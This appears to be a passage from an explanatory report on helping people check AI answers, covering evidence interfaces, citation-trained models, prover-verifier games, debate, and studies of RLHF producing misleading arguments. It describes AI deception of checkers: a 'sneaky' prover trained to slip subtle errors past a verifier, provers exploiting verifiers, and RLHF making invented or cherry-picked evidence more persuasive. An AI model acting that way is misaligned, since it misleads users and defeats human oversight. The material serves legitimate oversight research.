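Suppose a model answers a question about a town's housing plans with ten claims, each from a different long report, and one of the claims is false. The reader checks the claims in order and stops at the false one, which is equally likely to be in any position, so they check 5.5 claims on average. As in the BLIP study, finding a passage in a long document takes two searches and a look at 18 matches, or 20 steps.

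| Display | Steps for each claim | Average steps to find the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2 to find and open the report, 20 to find the passage, 1 to compare it with the claim | 127 |
| Links to the reports | 1 to open the report, 20 to find the passage, 1 to compare | 121 |
| Claim-level evidence | 1 to open the passage, 1 to compare | 11 |

Links to whole reports save very little time, because most of the work is finding the passage. If each comparison takes 20 seconds and every other step takes three seconds, the reader needs about eight minutes with either plain text or links, and about two minutes with claim-level evidence. The reader spends most of those two minutes on the check itself, reading and comparing.

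The count for claim-level evidence assumes that the interface shows the right passage. If it shows an irrelevant one, the reader has to search for the right one. If it shows only part of the relevant evidence, as in the lease example, the reader may finish all ten comparisons without finding the error.

### Evidence that nobody reads

An evidence panel can reassure people who never open it, as random citations did in Ding and colleagues' experiment. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, distinguishes cues that make checking easier from cues that make an answer seem more authoritative or complete. The label "three sources found" is mostly the second kind of cue. Showing the relevant sentence beside the claim is more useful because the reader can see at once if the two disagree.

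Showing everything can overload people, as PaperTrail's participants found. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest simple source links for straightforward questions and full claim-level evidence for complex or controversial ones. The amount of evidence shown should also depend on the stakes. In a medical summary, the interface could show the source for every drug dose by default and the evidence for background remarks only when the reader clicks.

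Highlighting creates a different problem, because readers may treat unflagged claims as safe. Suppose one claim in ten is false, and a tool flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. About 2.4% of the unflagged claims are then false. If each false claim would cost £1,000 and a check catches 90% of errors, checking an unflagged claim prevents an average loss of about £22. The check is barely worthwhile at £20 but clearly worthwhile at £2. So when easy-to-read evidence makes checking cheap, users should check the flagged claims first and then the others.

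### Making people look before they accept

*Cognitive forcing functions* are interface features that make people think before they can accept an answer, for example by imposing a wait or asking for their own answer first. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, an earlier study found that they made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Similarly, the review of AI advisers describes three other interventions that often reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Some participants became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI or wrongly rejecting it.

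Forced reflection also takes time from everyone. A 30-second wait before each of 200 answers a day adds 100 minutes without giving the user any more evidence. Showing the evidence first would use that time better. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about food science. The system retrieves facts from scientific papers and lets users inspect them before it shows the answer. Users can also correct the retrieved material and generate a new answer.

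Correcting the retrieval matters because some errors happen before the model writes anything. When someone asked an earlier version why spinach is good for gout, it looked up gout but failed to recognise spinach as a food to search for, and the only sign of the error was a missing row in a table.

Six food-science researchers tried VArify, and some inspected the evidence before revealing the answer and traced errors to their source. With so few participants and no comparison group, the study couldn't show whether VArify helped them catch more errors than an ordinary chatbot would have. It did find that users can't check for information missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge, a limit that applies to every design of this kind. If nobody uploaded the amendment to the lease, the letting agent could read every clause on the screen and still give a tenant the wrong notice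 period.

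## Training models to give evidence

An interface can show only the evidence that the model or the software around it has found. Developers can also train the model to give evidence by rewarding answers that people or programs can check. This training rewards better evidence, but it also rewards bad evidence that the person or program checking it accepts.

### Early models that cited their sources

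*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt by OpenAI to train a model to give evidence. The researchers connected GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote, and the software recorded a quotation only if the words were on the page. When the model finished browsing, it wrote an answer from the quotations it had collected.

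WebGPT's answers included quotations so that people comparing two answers could judge which was more accurate without researching the question themselves. OpenAI collected about 21,500 comparisons and used most of them to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that the reward model scored highest.

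56% of the time, people preferred these answers to ones written by humans using the same browser. They preferred them to the most popular answers on Reddit 69% of the time, even though the researchers had removed the citations for that comparison. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of the answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative.

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) made the reward more specific. Their DeepMind system, GopherCite, answered each question with a claim and a quotation from a page found through Google. The software could force the model to copy the quotation exactly. Raters judged whether the claim was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that the whole claim was true. They also chose the better of two answers, and the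 researchers trained a reward model on these choices.

Raters found the best version's answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on short factual questions and 67% of the time on questions that needed an explanation. Without this training, the best result on the explanation questions was 42%. Much of the gain came from choosing among attempts. On the factual questions, one version scored 50% with its first answer and 80% when the reward model picked the best of 64. When the system declined the roughly one third of questions on which its best answer scored lowest, the success rates on the rest rose to 90% for factual questions and 80% for explanation questions.

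A supported answer could still be false. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were true, so at least 36.9% had convincing support and were false. The share that were both true and informative was 22.2%, hardly better than the original model's 21.2% without citations. Some of the quotations came from satire or fiction, or contained metaphors that the answers presented as literal. For example, a model could support the false answer that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck with an accurate quotation from a page of folklore.

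GopherCite's training rewarded a match between the answer and the page, which is only the third of the five checks on a citation. Menick and colleagues did not filter out untrustworthy pages, and one quotation could not show what was on other pages. An answer could also match the page without answering the question. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that wears its seeds on the outside, and quoted a page with the same words.

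### Training against a weaker checker

A citation helps when somebody has already written down the answer, but when a model solves a new problem, the evidence is its working. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used grade-school maths problems to study how training affects people's ability to check that working.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for right answers. The model got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

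The researchers then trained the model in a game with a much smaller one. The large model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and the small model, the *verifier*, scores how likely each one is to be correct. In the main experiment, the prover's original training had used about a thousand times as much computation as the verifier's. The researchers instruct the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. Each round of training has three stages.

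1. The verifier trains on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. It learns to give a correct solution a higher score than an incorrect one to the same problem.
2. The prover trains on a separate set of problems. In the helpful role, it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns the most for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
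3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their starting state and begin again.

The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the scores of others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. A solution that scores at or below the average gets a reward of −1. A more convincing solution that scores 2 points above the average gets 2 if it fits the role, which means being correct for a helpful prover and incorrect for a sneaky one. If it doesn't fit the role, it gets −2.

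The sneaky role gives the verifier practice against deliberate deception. Once a trick has worked, examples of it go into the verifier's training data, so the prover has to find another in the next round. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones were subtler. One was for a problem about two flatmates who share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and 400 square feet to the gallon. The only error was in dividing 1,150 by 400, which gave 3.25 instead of 2.875. Rounding up then gave four gallons instead of three, so each flatmate's share came to $100 instead of $75.

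The verifier became harder to fool. When its training had used a hundredth of the prover's computation, none of three kinds of attack succeeded after the first round, even with 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation led to rambling nonsense, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, but Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that other settings would have worked better for those sizes.

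In the main test on people, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged them about as accurately as the solutions of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and the helpful prover solved many more problems than that model. This is striking because training had not rewarded the prover for being clear to people.

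Accuracy on the sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Tiredness could explain some of the fall, and Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed. If the fall is real, the game also produces a model that is good at deceiving people, and a developer would need to keep that model out of use.

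A more basic limit is that the game needs problems with known answers, because its rewards, like calibration rewards, depend on whether each answer is right. Developers must therefore train on problems where nobody needs the model's help and hope that the clear style carries over to problems where people do. Kirchner and colleagues trained on one set of problems and did not test whether the style carries over to other subjects.

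### The legibility tax

*Legibility* is how easily a verifier can follow and check a piece of reasoning. The *legibility tax* is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to give checkable solutions as well as right answers. OpenAI reports that training a model this way, with a prover-verifier game, improved accuracy half as much as training for right answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% with the game and 80% with training for right answers alone, a tax of 20 percentage points.

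Whether greater legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much better people can check the answers. Suppose that out of 100 problems, the more accurate model gets 80 right and the more legible one gets 60. Readers accept every right answer from both models, and they catch half of the more accurate model's wrong answers and 90% of the more legible model's. They therefore accept 10 wrong answers from the more accurate model and 4 from the more legible one. With the more legible model, they end up with 20 fewer right answers and 6 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as accepting a right answer does good.

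Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A *solver* is trained only to get right answers. A *translator* then rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep the same answer. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it argues for a wrong answer and is shown the right one so that it can avoid it. The table shows how often each system was right on 1,024 maths problems.

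| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. The comparison with the ordinary game may be too favourable to this method, because the single model in that game could not reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee say this could explain part of its poor result. The models were also small and old, and the whole system's accuracy was low.

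A bigger gap is that nobody tested the rewritten solutions on people. Kim and Lee observed that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured, and that the verifier became harder to fool. But accuracy alone can't show that the method works, since a translator that copied the solver's text word for word would also have scored 57%. A study would need to test whether the rewritten solutions help people catch more of the wrong answers, which make up 43% of the total.

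The solver's wrong answers are also a risk, because the translator has to write solutions that lead to them and could learn to do so persuasively. The reward partly guards against this by penalising rewrites of wrong answers that the verifier finds more convincing than average. However, it also penalises rewrites with below-average scores, so it doesn't consistently train the translator to make mistakes easy to see.

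Dividing the work between a solver and a translator also means developers don't have to train the solver's working to look a certain way. Kirchner and colleagues, who suggested a similar division, warn that such training may encourage a model to hide its intentions. Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning shows how this kind of training can go wrong.

### Guarantees against a dishonest model

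Tests of a trained model show only how often it fooled people or programs in those tests. Researchers who build on *interactive proofs*, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, aim for guarantees that cover every possible attempt to fool the verifier. One standard, *completeness*, is that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover. The other, *soundness*, is that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does.

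Amit and colleagues' *self-proving models* answer a question and then prove the answer to a verifier that a programmer wrote. Suppose a model answers that the largest number that divides both 84 and 30 is 6, and also supplies the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide that sum, so it can't be larger than 6, and a wrong answer can't pass the check regardless of its source.

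As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains, completeness is weaker for these models because it is an average over a particular range of questions. A model may therefore give a right answer and fail to prove it, in which case the user loses an answer but doesn't accept a false one. This only works where somebody can write the verifier. Lean's kernel is a very general verifier for mathematics, but nobody can write one for whether a tenant has been treated fairly.

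Hammond and Adam-Day's *neural interactive proofs* use a trained network as the verifier, as in the game with the sneaky prover. The theory concerns when an *equilibrium* of such a game, a state in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone, is a valid proof system. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium gives perfect completeness and soundness in an idealised version of their own game, where the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then responds as well as it can. Training real networks is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, so a trained verifier may still be fooled by a trick that did not appear in its training.

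In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a verifier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *doubly-efficient debate* treats a hard task as a long computation that sometimes asks a person for a judgement. If one debater misreports a step, the other can point to it, and the verifier has to check only that step. A few human judgements are then enough to catch a false claim. "Doubly efficient" means that neither the verifier nor the honest debater needs much computation, even if the dishonest debater has far more. But the guarantee assumes that the human judgements are correct, so it offers no protection when the person is wrong.

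Experiments have found that human and AI judges are more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors with a single adviser arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate has a reason to bring up. Most chatbot users, however, get answers from only one model.

### When a person does the checking

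Classical interactive proofs assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops this assumption. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that someone carries out properly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does carry it out properly. If a botched check might pass anything, the chance that a false claim passes is at most

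1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Suppose a proper check passes a false claim half the time. If a person carries out every check properly, a false claim has at most a 3.1% chance of passing five checks in a row. If they carry out each check properly only 90% of the time, the limit rises from 50% to 55% for one check and from 3.1% to 5.0% for five. A sixth check would lower it to 2.8%.

Extra checks help a careless reviewer catch false claims, but they also make the reviewer more likely to reject true ones, because one mistaken failure is enough for rejection. If the model always responds adequately, this reviewer is guaranteed to accept a true claim only 59% of the time with five checks and 53% with six. The real figures could be higher, since a botched check may still pass a true claim. More reliable checking reduces both kinds of error.

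Smaller checks may make people more reliable. The paper's example is the multiplication of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The reviewer can pick some columns of the claimed product at random, add them up, and compare the total with what the original matrices give for the same columns, instead of repeating the whole calculation. If any entry in the product is wrong, the two totals will differ for at least half of the possible choices of columns. Under the paper's assumed error rates, a reviewer who redoes the multiplication could accept a false product up to 6.2% of the time, while one who runs five random checks would accept a false product at most 3.3% of the time and a true product at least 91.1% of the time.

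The advantage depends on those assumed error rates. If the full multiplication is only half as demanding as the paper assumes, its limit falls to 3.4%, almost the same as for the five small checks. Nobody has tested the method on people, but in one earlier experiment, judges each saw a single step of an argument. They caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

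Random checks also work badly when an error is visible in only one place. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one. A reviewer checks requirements drawn at random, and does each check properly 90% of the time. The reviewer would need more than 300 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5%. Checking every requirement two or three times would take less work.

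Questioning a model without set checks gives no guarantee, and it can fail badly on hard subjects. The paper describes simulations in which one AI model defended an answer and another questioned it. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, it accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance was no sign that an answer was right. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the same questions, with the questioner accepting 73% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones. A person who questions a model about a subject they barely understand may, like Haiku, be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

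### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

The main objection to these methods is that training on human approval may teach a model to make wrong answers look well supported. Most chatbots are trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict what people approve of and the chatbot is then trained to score highly with it. If people approve of some bad evidence, the reward model will learn to give such evidence high scores.

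Selecting answers by a judge's score magnifies the effect of small weaknesses in the judge. Suppose a model can't answer a question, and the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly scoring each of its attempts as well supported. If the system submits the best-scoring of 64 independent attempts, as WebGPT did, there is about a 73% chance that at least one wrong attempt will be scored as well supported. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, because it makes the kinds of attempts that the judge scored highly more common.

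*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the objection on people. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the story in front of them and three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The table shows how often participants accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

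| Task | What the reward was based on | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | People's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | People's general preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. On the story questions, the model had invented evidence even before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more persuasive, for example because it included statistics. The model also quoted real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even people who checked the quotes against the story. Its programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. One such program passed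 only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the program the model wrote before RLHF.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result. During training on the story questions, the software cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, so the model usually could not know the answer. The reward models did not see the story, so they could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with the full stories, a newer model and room for the model to reason, its accuracy rose along with its reward.

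They did not repeat the tests on people or retrain the model for the programming task, where the software had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. Withholding the story from the reward model, as the original experiment did, is a reasonable way to imitate some supervision, because real supervisors often lack the time to read a long source. But that doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer.

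The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that training can produce arguments that fool people when the model can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognise one. Developers may face those conditions on very hard questions, even if their software has no bugs.

The choice of reward also seems to matter more than the use of reinforcement learning. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actual correctness, its accuracy improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. Kirchner and colleagues instead rewarded their prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. The prover often learned to exploit the verifier until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, although this generally took longer in later rounds. A pilot study found no clear improvement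 in people's ability to judge the solutions. The objection is therefore strongest against rewards for persuasion alone. Rewarding correctness as well avoids much of the problem, but only for questions whose answers are already known.

### Outside mathematics and code

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right. Elsewhere, developers can reward the parts of good evidence that a program can test, such as a working link or an exact quotation. Deciding whether a page supports a claim takes judgement, so a person or another model has to provide the reward, and the trained system may learn to exploit that judge's weaknesses.

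The audits of current products are consistent with this difference, though they don't prove that training caused it. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, nearly all the links worked, but the cited pages often didn't support the claims. Products that search the web now commonly attach sources, as WebGPT did. Training and product design have clearly changed how answers look, but there is much less sign that they have made the evidence dependable.

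The audits also can't separate the effects of training from those of the search software or the standing instructions that a company gives its model. Instructions are quick to change, but they may not be enough, since asking for valid results had only a small effect in *BAITBENCH*.

A fair test would compare the same model before and after training, with the same search tools and instructions, on questions whose answers the researchers know. It would measure how many right answers people accept and how many wrong ones they reject. Kirchner and colleagues did much of this for school mathematics. Menick and colleagues measured whether quotations supported the answers, but not whether they helped readers decide what to believe. Wen and colleagues came closest outside mathematics and code, using questions about stories, but the training on those questions was faulty. It is therefore still unproven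 that training has made models' evidence more useful to readers in medicine, law or everyday advice.

Developers could adapt the sneaky-prover game to answers that cite sources. On questions that experts had already settled, one prover would write honest answers with citations, and the other would use real quotations to support a false conclusion. A verifier that could open the cited pages would try to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Menick and colleagues similarly suggested using debate to provide a reward that discourages misleading quotations. In the standing-desk example, an opponent would earn a reward by quoting the rest of the sentence, where Hartley reports that the difference had disappeared by six months.
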